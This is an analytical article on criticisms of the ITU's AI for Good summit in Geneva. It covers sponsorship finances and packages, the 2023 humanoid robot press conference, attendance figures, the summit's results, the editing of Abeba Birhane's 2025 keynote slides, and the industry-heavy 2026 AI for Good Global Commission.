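# Criticisms of the ITU's AI for Good summit: hype, company influence and mandate

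## What the summit is, who runs it and who pays

The AI for Good Global Summit is a yearly conference and exhibition on artificial intelligence in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has run it since 2017. Its stated aim is to find uses of AI that help with problems such as hunger, disease and natural disasters, and to bring them into wider use, particularly in developing countries.

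Critics say the summit sells hype, because it puts robots and other products on a UN stage with more enthusiasm than evidence. They also say it gives technology companies a respectability that an ordinary trade fair could not, and that it has produced little that outsiders can check. They accuse the ITU of using the event to move into AI policy, beyond the remit its member states gave it. "AI for good" is also a loose label for any project that applies AI to a social problem, and criticism of that wider field does not automatically apply to the summit.

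### The ITU and its powers

Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to make their telegraph lines work together, eighty years before the UN existed. Today it coordinates the world's use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and develops technical standards. According to its press release *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), the ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including universities, civil society groups and regional bodies. Many of these other members are companies. Huawei, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and China Mobile are "Sector Members", which pay a yearly fee and work alongside governments in the study groups that draft ITU standards.

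Only states vote on the agency's purpose, at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years (Bucharest in 2022, Doha in November 2026). IT-Online (2026), a South African news site, described the conference as the ITU's highest decision-making meeting. It elects the Secretary-General (Doreen Bogdan-Martin since 2023), sets limits for the budget and passes the resolutions that set the staff's work. Its resolution on AI is Resolution 214, from 2022. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states acts as the governing body, according to the ITU's account of the Council's work.

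The ITU's standards, called Recommendations, are technical texts that experts from governments and companies agree on. They are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. The ITU also has a few treaties that bind the states that ratify them, such as the Radio Regulations, but no parliament ratifies a Recommendation. Recommendations can still be widely adopted when products have to work together, as happened with H.264, the format of much online video. Whatever the ITU agrees about AI will therefore take effect mainly if companies choose to build it into their products, which gives the agency a reason besides money to want them involved.

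### How the summit grew

The ITU launched the summit in 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions for new technology. *Sponsorship Opportunities*, an ITU web page from the summit's first years, offers corporate sponsors networking with VIPs, branding and a "captive audience" for their technologies. The page lists XPRIZE and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, as partners.

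The summit grew from about 500 participants in 2017 to an event at Palexpo, Geneva's largest convention centre, in 2025, according to *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a set of ITU slides for the Council. It moved online during the pandemic, and the ITU afterwards kept the online programme as a year-round platform with its own networking app.

As the summit moved into larger halls, it added new events. One is the Innovation Factory, a contest for start-ups. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024), that year's contest ended a year-long search with four finalists, who each had four minutes to pitch to a panel of judges. In 2024 the ITU also held a governance day before the summit, with a morning meeting of about 200 officials, researchers and technologists and afternoon panels open to the public. The 2025 programme included an "AI Governance Dialogue"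 on the Thursday and an exchange on AI standards on the Friday. By 2026 there were also national pavilions (the United States, China and Malawi each had one), a film festival, a youth zone, a track on quantum technology and more than 100 demonstrations, including a robot that makes raclette. The 2026 summit also hosted the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, a new high-level advisory group.

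Switzerland co-convenes the summit, and more than 50 UN bodies are partners. In a report to its Council, the ITU places the AI for Good platform "at the heart" of its efforts on AI.

### Who pays

The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the Council in April 2026, lists cash payments by donor and purpose. The entries for the 2025 summit add up to about 2.6 million Swiss francs (CHF; a franc is worth a little more than a US dollar). A workshop, a lunch and a "golden" sponsorship, listed under separate labels, bring the total to about CHF 2.8 million, more than half of the CHF 5.16 million in sponsorship that the ITU received for all its events that year.

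The largest single payment, CHF 260,000, came from Switzerland's foreign ministry. The law firm DLA Piper paid CHF 250,000 and China Mobile CHF 221,000, including the workshop. China Telecom and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, paid CHF 187,500 each, and Microsoft paid CHF 180,000. China's three big state-owned operators (Mobile, Telecom and Unicom) together supplied almost a fifth of the total, more than Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and IBM combined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list. Google is listed with CHF 786,136, but that was for the AI Skills Coalition, a training programme under the AI for Good name, and not for the summit. Typical sponsors in 2025 were telecoms operators, equipment makers, consultancies and cloud companies, often already members of the ITU.

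For 2026, the March press release lists Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as "diamond" sponsors, the top tier. Two government ministries, one from South Korea and one from Japan, are gold sponsors, and the consultancy EY and the publisher John Wiley & Sons are silver sponsors. Google, TikTok, Lenovo and HP are listed below them as networking partners. The list was early, and according to the slides for the Council there were "many more in the pipeline".

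The ITU also contributes its own money. It ended 2025 with a surplus of CHF 11.44 million in its regular budget. In *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), the secretariat asked the Council to spend CHF 1 million of this surplus on 18 consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good, and the Council agreed in May 2026. These workers' tasks include machine-learning contests, technical guidance for developing countries and signing up corporate sponsors.

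This does not make the ITU as a whole dependent on the summit's sponsors, since CHF 2.8 million is less than 2 per cent of its 2025 regular budget of CHF 164.3 million. The summit itself depends on them more, because they pay for many of the things visitors see there.

### What a sponsor gets

The ITU's *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure* is a detailed price list. These are some of the packages.

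| Package, 2025 | Price (CHF) | What the sponsor received |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 250,000 | A showcase on the main stage and a company talk on a smaller one; the welcome address at the speakers' reception; a seat at the UN leaders' lunch and two at the AI governance lunch; a 25 m² stand; ten Leaders Passes |
| Gold | 150,000 | A company talk on a smaller stage; a seat at the AI governance lunch; a 15 m² stand; six Leaders Passes |
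| Gala dinner | 130,000 | A welcome address and a ten-minute presentation to up to 250 guests; a VIP table |
| Leaders Lounge | 100,000 | A 30-minute presentation and a demonstration area in the VIP lounge |
| Innovation Factory final | 100,000 | A welcome address and a place on the jury |
| Workshop | 35,000 | A two-hour session of the sponsor's own design, for 50 people |
| Wi-Fi | 35,000 | The name of the network and a logo on the login page |
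| Equipped exhibition stand | 4,800–15,800 | 2 to 9 m², with one Gold Pass |

Nearly all the packages included displaying the sponsor's logo around the venue, on the event's website and in its newsletters. Diamond sponsors also got help arranging up to three private meetings with other participants. Sponsors in the top two tiers got a filmed interview and a place on the Secretary-General's VIP tour of the exhibition.

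Some ITU members seem to have received the 25 per cent member discount listed in the ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* (2023). The Technology Innovation Institute and China Telecom each paid exactly three quarters of the diamond price, and South Korea's science ministry paid exactly three quarters of the gold price. DLA Piper, also a member, paid the full CHF 250,000.

Most of these items, such as stands, lounges and speaking slots, are also sold by commercial conference organisers, but people don't mistake a sponsored lunch at a telecoms fair for the view of a public body. A few, such as the lunch with UN leaders and the tour with the Secretary-General, are things only a UN agency can offer. The place on the jury is the oddest item, because the ITU describes the Innovation Factory as a UN-led platform, yet a company could pay CHF 100,000 to help choose its winner.

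The brochure does not list a speaking slot in the governance plenary, or any part in setting a standard, for sale. The ITU kept the right to approve in advance the content of events that sponsors held elsewhere in Geneva on the day before the opening, but the brochure includes no such condition for workshops inside the venue.

Individuals could also buy access. In 2025 a general ticket was free, a Gold Pass cost CHF 890, and a Leaders Pass, which included the lounge and the gala dinner, cost CHF 4,900. In 2026 the ITU began to charge for ordinary entry. *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, on the city's visitor site, lists the cheapest full-price adult ticket at CHF 50 and the two upper passes at their 2025 prices. On the ITU's own site, Bustos Iliescu (2026) writes in *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* that the more expensive passes offer "more direct, high-level interactions". Delegations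 from member states, UN staff and under-18s still get in free. The press release extends free entry to civil society organisations, but the slides for the Council limit this to two Gold Passes for each non-governmental organisation accredited at the UN in Geneva.

In its report on the 2025 contributions, the ITU defends sponsorship as a means of "fostering inclusive participation" and treats the variety of donors as a sign that many kinds of organisation support its work. Both points have some merit, since someone had to pay for the free tickets in 2025 and the donors range from a Catalan research foundation to the canton of Geneva. But an African charity with no office in Geneva gains nothing from a sponsor's VIP table, and the variety of donors is little evidence of what each one gets.

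### What is not public

The ITU has named its sponsors for 2026 by tier, without giving amounts. If it keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the payments in a Council paper in the first half of 2027. The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2024* (2025) names donors but not purposes, so readers cannot use it to work out the summit's share of that year's CHF 33.8 million. For example, it lists CHF 250,000 from the Saudi oil company Aramco without saying what the money was for.

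Both lists cover only cash, so they omit loans of equipment, software or staff. The lists, the brochures and the Council's budget paper also don't give the summit's ticket income or the cost of staging it, including venue hire at Palexpo and staff time. Audited accounts might provide some of this information, but on the ITU's register the *Financial Operating Report and Audited Financial Statements for the financial year 2025* (2026) is open only to users with a member login. The 2024 statements (2025) are public.

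In Resolution 1439, which released the CHF 1 million for consultants, the Council told the Secretary-General to report to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha on AI for Good's finances, including contributions in kind, and to recommend how the platform "can be sustained".

### The development goals and AI-washing

Much of what the ITU offers sponsors is tied to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. They include ending hunger (goal 2), good health (goal 3) and good education (goal 4). The ITU presents the summit as a way to reach them faster.

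The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are broad enough that almost any product can claim a link to one, as a tutoring app can to education or a fitness tracker to health. Critics call it "AI-washing", after "greenwashing", when a company uses the language of the goals to make an AI product, or itself, look more beneficial than the evidence shows. They can cite the ITU's own 2023 brochure, in which it invited sponsors to "align your brand with the UN & the SDGs" and to "boost credibility to stand out from competitors". The top package cost CHF 200,000, and the brochure listed no requirement for sponsors to show results.

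The 2024 winner of the summit's contest for start-ups that use AI to achieve the SDGs shows how a product comes to be linked to one of those goals. Stemuli, an American company, makes a gaming platform in a virtual world that uses AI to fit lessons to each pupil's interests. The ITU's report on that year's summit presents the platform as a way to "transform education", particularly for underserved communities, and elsewhere lists personalised AI learning as a contribution to goal 4. The ITU wrote the report with the consultancy Deloitte, whose consulting arm paid the agency CHF 130,000 in 2024.

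The report lists many open questions about AI, including bias, privacy, surveillance, environmental harm and how schools can use the technology without widening gaps in access and quality. It does not apply any of these questions to Stemuli. Its account of the platform describes what the company aims to do but gives no test scores, number of pupils or comparison with other ways of teaching. Stemuli may well help children to learn, and the company may have figures that the summit brochure leaves out, but a school could not tell from the report whether the platform works.

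## The 2023 robot press conference and the summit's results

The summit's best-known event is a press conference that the ITU held in Geneva on 7 July 2023, at the end of that year's programme. Reporters questioned nine humanoid robots, which sat or stood on a podium beside their makers. Critics consider it the clearest example of hype at the summit because the robots' answers were reported worldwide, but the organisers did not make clear how the robots had produced them.

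### The questions and the answers

IT-Online listed the nine robots beforehand. Sophia, from Hanson Robotics, already held the title of "innovation ambassador" at the UN Development Programme. Ameca came from the British firm Engineered Arts. Grace was a health-care robot in a nurse's uniform, and Desdemona was a singer with purple hair. Ai-Da painted, Nadine and Geminoid were likenesses of their makers, and 4NE-1 and Beomni were general-purpose machines. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit*, one of the robots interrupted the moderator's opening explanation of the event's purpose by saying, "I'm sorry. I don't understand."

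Asked early on whether robots could govern better than people, Sophia said they could lead with "a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders" and without human bias. David Hanson, its maker, disagreed, objecting that all of Sophia's data come from humans and so carry human biases, according to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023). Sophia then gave a milder answer about people and AI working together, but the first answer still made headlines, including eNCA's *AI robots at UN reckon they could run the world better*.

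Another reporter asked Ameca whether it meant to rebel against its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting next to it. Ameca replied, "My creator has been nothing but kind to me." Grace said it would work alongside humans and would "not be replacing any existing jobs". Ben Goertzel, whose company SingularityNET helped develop Grace, asked whether it was sure, and it said it was, according to Gulf Times' *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans*.

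The organisers had asked reporters to speak slowly and clearly and told them that any delays would be due to the internet connection, not the robots. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) describes awkward pauses, audio problems and "some stilted or inconsistent replies".

### How the robots produced speech

A talking robot in 2023 usually ran several programs. Speech-recognition software turned the reporter's question into text, which went to a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of writing which words are likely to follow which. The text often came with instructions about the character the model should play. A voice synthesiser read out the model's reply while other software moved the robot's face.

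Ameca's language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. Jackson told Fortune that the model took about two seconds to process a question and assemble a sentence (Taylor, 2023, *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*). He said the company programmed the robot to look up to the left and break eye contact while it waited, so that people would not think it had frozen. Many viewers saw that glance after the question about rebellion and took it for an exasperated eye-roll. By Jackson's account, the organisers' explanation of the delays was also incomplete, at least for Ameca. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, so a poor connection would have lengthened the wait, but the model would have needed the two seconds of processing on any connection.

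The ITU's *Working together for a better AI future*, published the week after, described the exchanges as "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". Reporters could not confirm this. According to Newsday, the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers. Hanson Robotics' own website showed that Sophia sometimes used lines from a team of writers. *Exploring the potential of humanoid robots for social good*, Timoshenko's preview of the robots for the ITU, also raises doubt about Geminoid by calling it a "tele-operated android", meaning that a person controls it from a distance.

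None of this proves that anyone wrote an answer in advance, and there is some evidence that the most notorious one came from a language model. Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023) notes that the reporter who asked about leadership ended the question by mentioning the "disastrous decisions made by our human leaders". Chatbots tend to go along with the premise of a question, as Sophia's answer did. "Unscripted" is therefore probably fair for a good part of the event, but "spontaneous" is more misleading because it suggests that a robot was volunteering an opinion.

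The ITU put the unedited, roughly 40-minute recording online, so anyone can check what the robots and their makers said. The recording does not show which robots used a language model, which had prepared lines and which had a human operator. The organisers could have quickly explained this to reporters.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

In PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up*, Rich Stanton objected that nobody could tell how much was scripted, and that blaming the connection for the delays felt "like smoke-and-mirrors". Some robots started answering before the reporter had finished, apparently because a phrase had triggered them. Stanton attributed the sinister-sounding lines to language models repeating our own science fiction, and dismissed Grace's promise about jobs as plainly false.

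The serious argument behind the mockery is that a fluent answer is poor evidence that a machine understands the question, and no evidence that it has helped anyone who is hungry or ill. Grace's maker and buyers will decide whether the robot replaces a nurse, so its own answer, "Yes, I am sure", does not help predict whether it will. Jackson made a similar point about Ameca, saying it is easy to imagine that the robot works like a human because it seems to listen and then speak, but "it does not".

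The link to the development goals was also weak. In the preview, Timoshenko matches the robots to individual goals. Sophia can promote gender equality as a role model for girls, and Ai-Da "could potentially reduce waste" because it makes art in various media. Geminoid can give remote lectures, but a person can also do this with a laptop. The preview mentions that Nadine has worked in banks and homes for the elderly, but gives no trial results for any of the nine robots.

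Two journalists who attended had similar doubts. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *Governing artificial intelligence*, a podcast from later that month, Dorian Burkhalter interviewed the robot Nadine, which said it wanted to visit the beach and try new food, though it cannot eat. Asked about its purpose, Nadine said it was, among other things, "to explore the potential of AI for good", and Burkhalter thought it was reciting the UN's publicity material. Burkhalter also counted dozens of sessions on the benefits of AI and only three on governance, though the ITU gave governance its own day the following year.

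In the ITU's defence, the moderator opened the press conference by saying it would show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics, and how robotics could support the SDGs, as recorded in the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023). Robots also attract media coverage that a session on standards would not. The ITU openly values this attention. In its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General tells the Council that AI for Good creates "viral moments" which raise the ITU's "visibility and credibility". Some of the robots had also already been put to use. Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, Nadine's maker, told SWI swissinfo.ch that the robot had run bingo games in a Singapore care home, where residents with mild dementia chose to talk to it and some called it their only friend.

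The defence is fairly strong for robots with a physical task. An audience that watches a machine carry aid over rubble can see that it works. The press conference showed that software could produce sentences about regulation and trust, which anyone who had used ChatGPT already knew by July 2023. It also showed the robots' limitations, but largely by accident, and Jackson explained the most famous one only three days later, in emails to a magazine.

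### Robots after 2023

Robots featured again at the 2024 summit. Gulf Times' *Robots play soccer at Geneva AI showcase* (2024) reports that student-programmed robots played football and androids answered trivia questions near displays of prosthetic limbs that adapt to their wearer and devices that help visually impaired people avoid obstacles. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, pointed to less visible uses of AI, such as flood forecasting. Robots were also interviewed again, and UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024) quotes one, Desdemona, claiming "a crucial role in detecting and preventing deepfakes", with no evidence that it had ever detected one.

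In 2025, robotics accounted for 100 of the 150 exhibitors, according to the ITU's *AI for Good 2025* (2025). One pair of robots supported mental health, for example by taking patients through a standard questionnaire. Teams of 10- to 18-year-olds built machines to sort and move "patients" in a model disaster zone. UN News (2025) also mentions an orchard robot and a self-sanitising mobile toilet. In her opening speech, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, said that people need to learn "how to discern between performance and understanding". Critics had made a similar point about 2023.

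The 2026 exhibition was similarly mixed. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) has photographs of a dancing robot, a robot performing martial arts and a robot dog from China Mobile, a large sponsor of the previous summit. In a preview for its Council, the ITU also promised hand exoskeletons for rehabilitation, all-terrain vehicles that deliver humanitarian aid, a low-cost robot that teaches children to wash their hands and a box that runs a digital classroom without internet or mains power. These are much easier to connect to a development goal than the robot cellist the ITU listed in the same preview.

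### How many people come

The ITU often cites attendance as a sign of the summit's success, but its figures do not always count the same thing. The table compares the in-person attendance chart that the ITU showed its Council in May 2026 with other published figures. Several of these include participants in the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development whose yearly meeting is now held in Geneva the same week as the AI summit.

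| Year | In person, on the ITU's chart | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 500 | – |
| 2018 | 700 | – |
| 2019 | 2,000 | – |
| 2020–22 | Online only | – |
| 2023 | 2,500 | More than 3,000 on site |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 10,000 registered in person; 25,000 in the online community |
| 2025 | 11,000 | 15,000 registrations; over 11,000 at the summit and the WSIS event together |
| 2026 | – | Over 12,000 at the summit and the WSIS Forum together; about 4,000 at the summit alone |

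The 2024 figures are the most confusing. UN News opens its story with "a staggering 25,000 enthusiasts" from 145 countries, and explains only near the end that this number was the size of the online community. Another 10,000 people registered to attend in person, twice the number in the chart, presumably because many people who sign up for a free event do not come.

The chart gives 11,000 for the 2025 summit, but the ITU's report to the Council gives "over 11 000" for the summit and the WSIS event combined. If both figures come from the same count, some of the apparent doubling since 2024 comes from adding a second conference.

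Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva as countries debate* (2026) reports record attendance in 2026, but this claim has the same problem. The combined total did rise, to over 12,000 according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). However, Richardson (2026), an attendee, wrote in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland* that about 4,000 people attended the summit itself, fewer than the ITU's own number for 2024. Richardson gives no source for the estimate. A fall would not be surprising in the first year of paid entry, but a separate count from the ITU would be needed to establish whether attendance fell.

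By any of these figures, the summit is several times larger than it was in 2017. This growth is evidence of interest in AI and of the ITU's ability to gather people, but not of the summit's results.

### Two working groups that outlasted the summit

Frederic Werner, a co-founder of the summit, told GZERO Media that the ITU had stayed "true to our original mission" of finding practical uses for AI. The clearest support for his claim comes from two focus groups, which are temporary ITU working groups that outsiders can join. A focus group cannot issue a Recommendation, but it can draft material for one of the permanent study groups to adopt.

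The ITU created a focus group on machine learning for 5G networks in November 2017, five months after the first summit. Its work led to Recommendation Y.3172 in 2019, which sets out a common design for adding machine learning to a telecoms network. A "pipeline" collects and prepares data from the network, feeds them to a model and applies the model's output to the network, for instance by shifting capacity to a crowded area. Operators can first train and test the model in a "sandbox", away from live traffic. In the 2026 report to the Council, the ITU lists a toolkit for machine learning in 5G among one study group's current activities.

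This is a concrete product that outsiders can read. The ITU would probably have produced something like it without a summit, since network engineers had their own reasons to want it. It benefits the development goals only indirectly, and only if operators choose to use the design. The ITU's entry on the toolkit lists no operators that use it.

The focus group on AI for health, which the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 2018, is closer to the summit's stated aim. Its task was to develop a standard way to test medical AI, so that hospitals and regulators could compare products. The WHO used the group's work in its 2023 guidance on regulating AI in health. At that year's summit, the two agencies, joined by the World Intellectual Property Organization, presented a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, according to the ITU's *Flagship United Nations AI event kicked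 off in Geneva at historic moment*.

Eight years after the initiative started, the ITU still lists it under "pre-standardization". Guidance for regulators is useful, but it does not show that patients got better diagnoses. Showing that would take studies in clinics that neither agency runs.

### Projects and prizes

The summit's individual projects are harder to follow. The 2018 meeting ended with 35 proposals, and the start-up contest has since chosen a series of winners, such as the education company Stemuli in 2024. To judge them, an outsider would need to know which proposals received funding, whether anyone built them, who used them and whether anyone evaluated them independently.

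The ITU has some of the material for such a list. In 2025 it inventoried more than 100 of its AI activities and considered whether to expand, keep or end each one. In its report to the Council, it gives strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and resources needed as examples of its criteria. Measured benefit to users is not among these examples. The report's summary of the review lists no activity that the ITU decided to end, and its account of AI for Good does not cover what happened to the 35 proposals or to any past prizewinner.

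Many of the other reported results are counts. The ITU reports "over 470 AI standards and related publications in development or published", a figure that combines finished texts with drafts. Its directory of AI projects across the UN grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025, but the projects belong to many agencies, and some of the increase may come from better reporting.

A few entries are more concrete. Finalists of a 2025 contest on early warning of disasters are receiving support in pilot projects in selected countries. A separate tool maps where people live beyond the reach of mobile alerts. It has results for 33 countries, and the ITU is training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use it. Unlike a robot's speech, both could be checked by measuring whether warnings reach more people than before. The ITU does not report such results yet, which is reasonable for pilots that have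 just begun but less reasonable for proposals from 2018.

### Who decides what is good

Payal Arora, who writes about technology in poorer countries, argues that technology companies looking for their next billion customers present their work in the Global South as altruism. In *How ‘AI for Good’ is Bad for Product Design* (2024), an extract from a book, she writes that "AI for Good projects driven by tech philanthropy" spread the idea that technology can solve the problems of "the natives". She compares this with British rule in India, when Lord Macaulay promoted English as a gift to people whose own languages and learning he thought inferior.

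Arora also makes the practical objection that designers with a false picture of poor people build products that work badly for them. She cites a test in which Meta researchers found that five companies' image-recognition systems were 15 to 20 per cent better at identifying household objects from the United States than those from low-income homes in Burkina Faso and Somalia. The systems had more trouble identifying a bar of soap than a bottle of liquid soap. She proposes collecting data from more places and treating poor users as people who want romance and play as much as anyone, instead of as virtuous strivers.

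The extract criticises companies, aid agencies and the wider "AI for good" label. It does not mention the ITU or its summit, so it is not evidence about what happens in Geneva. Some features of the summit also count against a charge of paternalism. The youth robotics contest, for example, held national championships in 22 countries in 2025, most of them in the Global South. The ITU also describes a generative AI contest as a response to needs in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh. But in its report to the Council, the ITU names the UN's food agency as the partner for another project, an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, and does not say whether any farmers helped to design the service.

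## Company influence: the 2025 keynote and the 2026 Commission

The complaint that companies have too much influence at the summit rests mainly on two cases. In July 2025 a keynote speaker said the organisers had made her cut criticism of Israel and of large technology firms from her slides. A year later the ITU launched an advisory commission made up mostly of company leaders.

### The keynote of 8 July 2025

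Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and studies bias in AI systems and their data. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the summit had invited her to a fireside chat every year and that she had declined because it did not seem worth her time. She accepted in 2025 because the invitation was for a keynote. Her talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can solve most social and political problems.

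Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she sent an abstract more than a month before the summit and her slides a week before. About two hours before the talk, the organisers told her they had flagged it. She could either change the slides or drop them and hold a fireside chat. She thought it better to deliver some of her message than none, and spent about an hour going through the slides with the organisers.

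Birhane and the organisers disagreed over a slide with the words "No AI for War Crimes" and the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. Birhane told Goudarzi that the organisers wanted her to remove the image or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not incriminate those five companies in particular. She refused, and they told her she would have to withdraw. About ten minutes later, shortly before she went on stage, the organisers changed their minds. Birhane suspects they were worried because another speaker, who was there, had suggested she talk to The New York Times.

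These are the changes she describes.

| Subject | Original slides | Slides shown on stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Palestine and Israel | Mentioned | All mentions removed |
| Term for the crimes | "Genocide" | "War crimes" |
| Meta | A slide linking the company to illegal downloading of data | Slide removed |
| "No AI for War Crimes" | Slide with five company logos | Slide kept |

Birhane put both versions online, so readers can compare them.

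### What the audience still heard

Much of her criticism of companies remained after the slides were altered. In the altered version, *AI for Social Good*, Birhane (2025) still wrote that companies which "enable war crimes" and "retaliate against critics" are not reliable stewards of social good. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she named Microsoft and Google on stage. She accused both of advertising good works while holding contracts with governments involved in war crimes, and said people had lost their jobs for pointing out Microsoft's contracts. She called on the UN to end its partnerships with such companies, and wanted cloud computing covered by "dual use" rules, which apply to goods with both civilian and military uses.

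Most of Birhane's talk was about AI in public life, not the summit. Her best example was Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess people applying for welfare. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, used only 15 criteria and asked outsiders to examine the design. Birhane said the developers "did everything right", but the city still had to halt the project. She concluded that using current AI on complex social problems is like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

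That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Smart Check shows that careful design may not be enough when a system judges people's claims to welfare, but it is weak evidence about flood warnings or tools that map mobile coverage. She also cited an audit in which language models associated a sentence in standard American English with intelligence and the same sentence in another dialect with laziness and stupidity. The audit covered GPT-2, RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is stronger evidence about models from 2019 to 2023 than about later ones.

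On her last slide, Birhane asked the summit's organisers to judge their impact by results in society instead of attendance or the number of apps, and to make room for criticism. Three days later, the ITU (2025) put attendance near the top of its closing press release. Birhane did give the organisers some credit on stage, saying that allowing her to speak there was "a good start".

### How much rests on her account

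Almost everything known about the negotiation comes from Birhane. Goudarzi interviewed her no more than two days after the talk, and Jefford (2025), in *Daily Brief*, summarised a Geneva Solutions story that was also based on an interview with her. These reports show that she gave a consistent account from the start, but neither adds a second witness. Comparing the two sets of slides can confirm what changed, but not who asked for the changes, what the organisers threatened or why they gave way.

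The ITU has not publicly disputed Birhane's account. It told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society, but did not deny demanding cuts. An organisation wrongly accused of censoring a speaker would usually deny it, so her account is probably accurate in its main points. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her since or apologised.

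The official video lacks the first five or six minutes of the talk, and Birhane says the organisers gave no reason. Digital Watch's transcript also starts partway through and covers 868 seconds of speech, about six minutes less than the 20-minute slot. A technical fault or a deliberate cut could explain the gap equally well.

The organisers' motive is also unclear. Birhane concludes that the ITU wanted to protect business, though she does not say that any company asked for the cuts. The argument over the logos supports her conclusion, because Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco had paid towards that year's summit. But the slide about Meta was cut even though Meta is not on the list of payments, and three of the terms the organisers objected to were Gaza, Palestine and Israel. Israel is an ITU member state, and UN agencies are often nervous about accusing a member of genocide from their own stage.

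Neither motive would excuse the timing. The organisers had her slides for a week, and anyone who read the abstract would have expected a talk critical of technology companies. They could have raised objections by email and given her time to answer or withdraw. By waiting until the last morning, they left her two hours to choose between a weaker talk and no talk.

### The speaker count

Birhane also counted the Centre Stage speakers, using affiliations from the summit's website. Of the 82 speakers, 37 (45 per cent) came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. She does not identify the other 37 in the text of her post, but at a UN event they were presumably mostly ministers, diplomats and staff of international organisations.

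Company speakers were therefore just short of a majority. Birhane calls industry's presence "overwhelming", which is fair in comparison with civil society, since companies had twelve speakers for each one from a rights group or charity, but less accurate for the programme as a whole.

The count is useful evidence of whom the audience saw, but it covers one stage in one year and does not show how long each person spoke, who chose them or what they said. It also doesn't separate speakers whom the ITU invited from those whose companies had bought a sponsor package with a main-stage slot. Birhane infers that the industry "actively curated" the summit's idea of what is good, but to show this she would need evidence that companies chose topics or got them dropped. Her account of what happened to her own slides comes closer to such evidence, although the organisers intervened in that case.

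### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU announced the AI for Good Global Commission in early July 2026. Its co-chairs are Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and the ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. Benioff told Axios that the commission would bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026).

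The launch announcement in ITEdgeNews, *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, lists 44 founding members, including the chairs. They divide as follows.

| Main affiliation | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Pfizer, ZTE |
| Governments | 8 | Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Singapore, Nigeria |
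| International bodies | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization, African Union |
| Non-profits | 2 | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |
| Trade associations | 1 | GSMA, for mobile operators |

Companies hold 61 per cent of the Commission's seats, a larger share than they had among Birhane's 82 speakers. The two non-profit members are Jesper Brodin, who chairs a group of business leaders, and Father Eric Salobir, who also advises the Holy See. No member represents a university, a trade union or a human rights organisation. The American and Chinese governments have no seats either, though companies from both countries do.

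The AI for Good Global Commission cannot make rules. The *About Us* page on an early version of its website says that members will meet once a year at the summit, study how AI is used and issue "clear calls to action". Their subjects are trust in AI, access to it, and its use on global problems. Trust includes the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI, which in practice means advising on how far governments should regulate companies, including the members' own.

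The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* shows similar conflicts of interest. The Commission will examine how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI, and its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and senior executives of Microsoft and Google. It will also study AI agents, which Salesforce sells. These people know the subjects well, but they also have a large financial stake in the conclusions. An ordinary safeguard would be to balance them with independent experts.

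It is unclear whether companies pay for the Commission. The overview says that the ITU will provide the secretariat, but neither the overview nor the website names a source of funds. Some members' companies sponsor the summit, but that doesn't show that they also fund the Commission.

### The open letter and what changed

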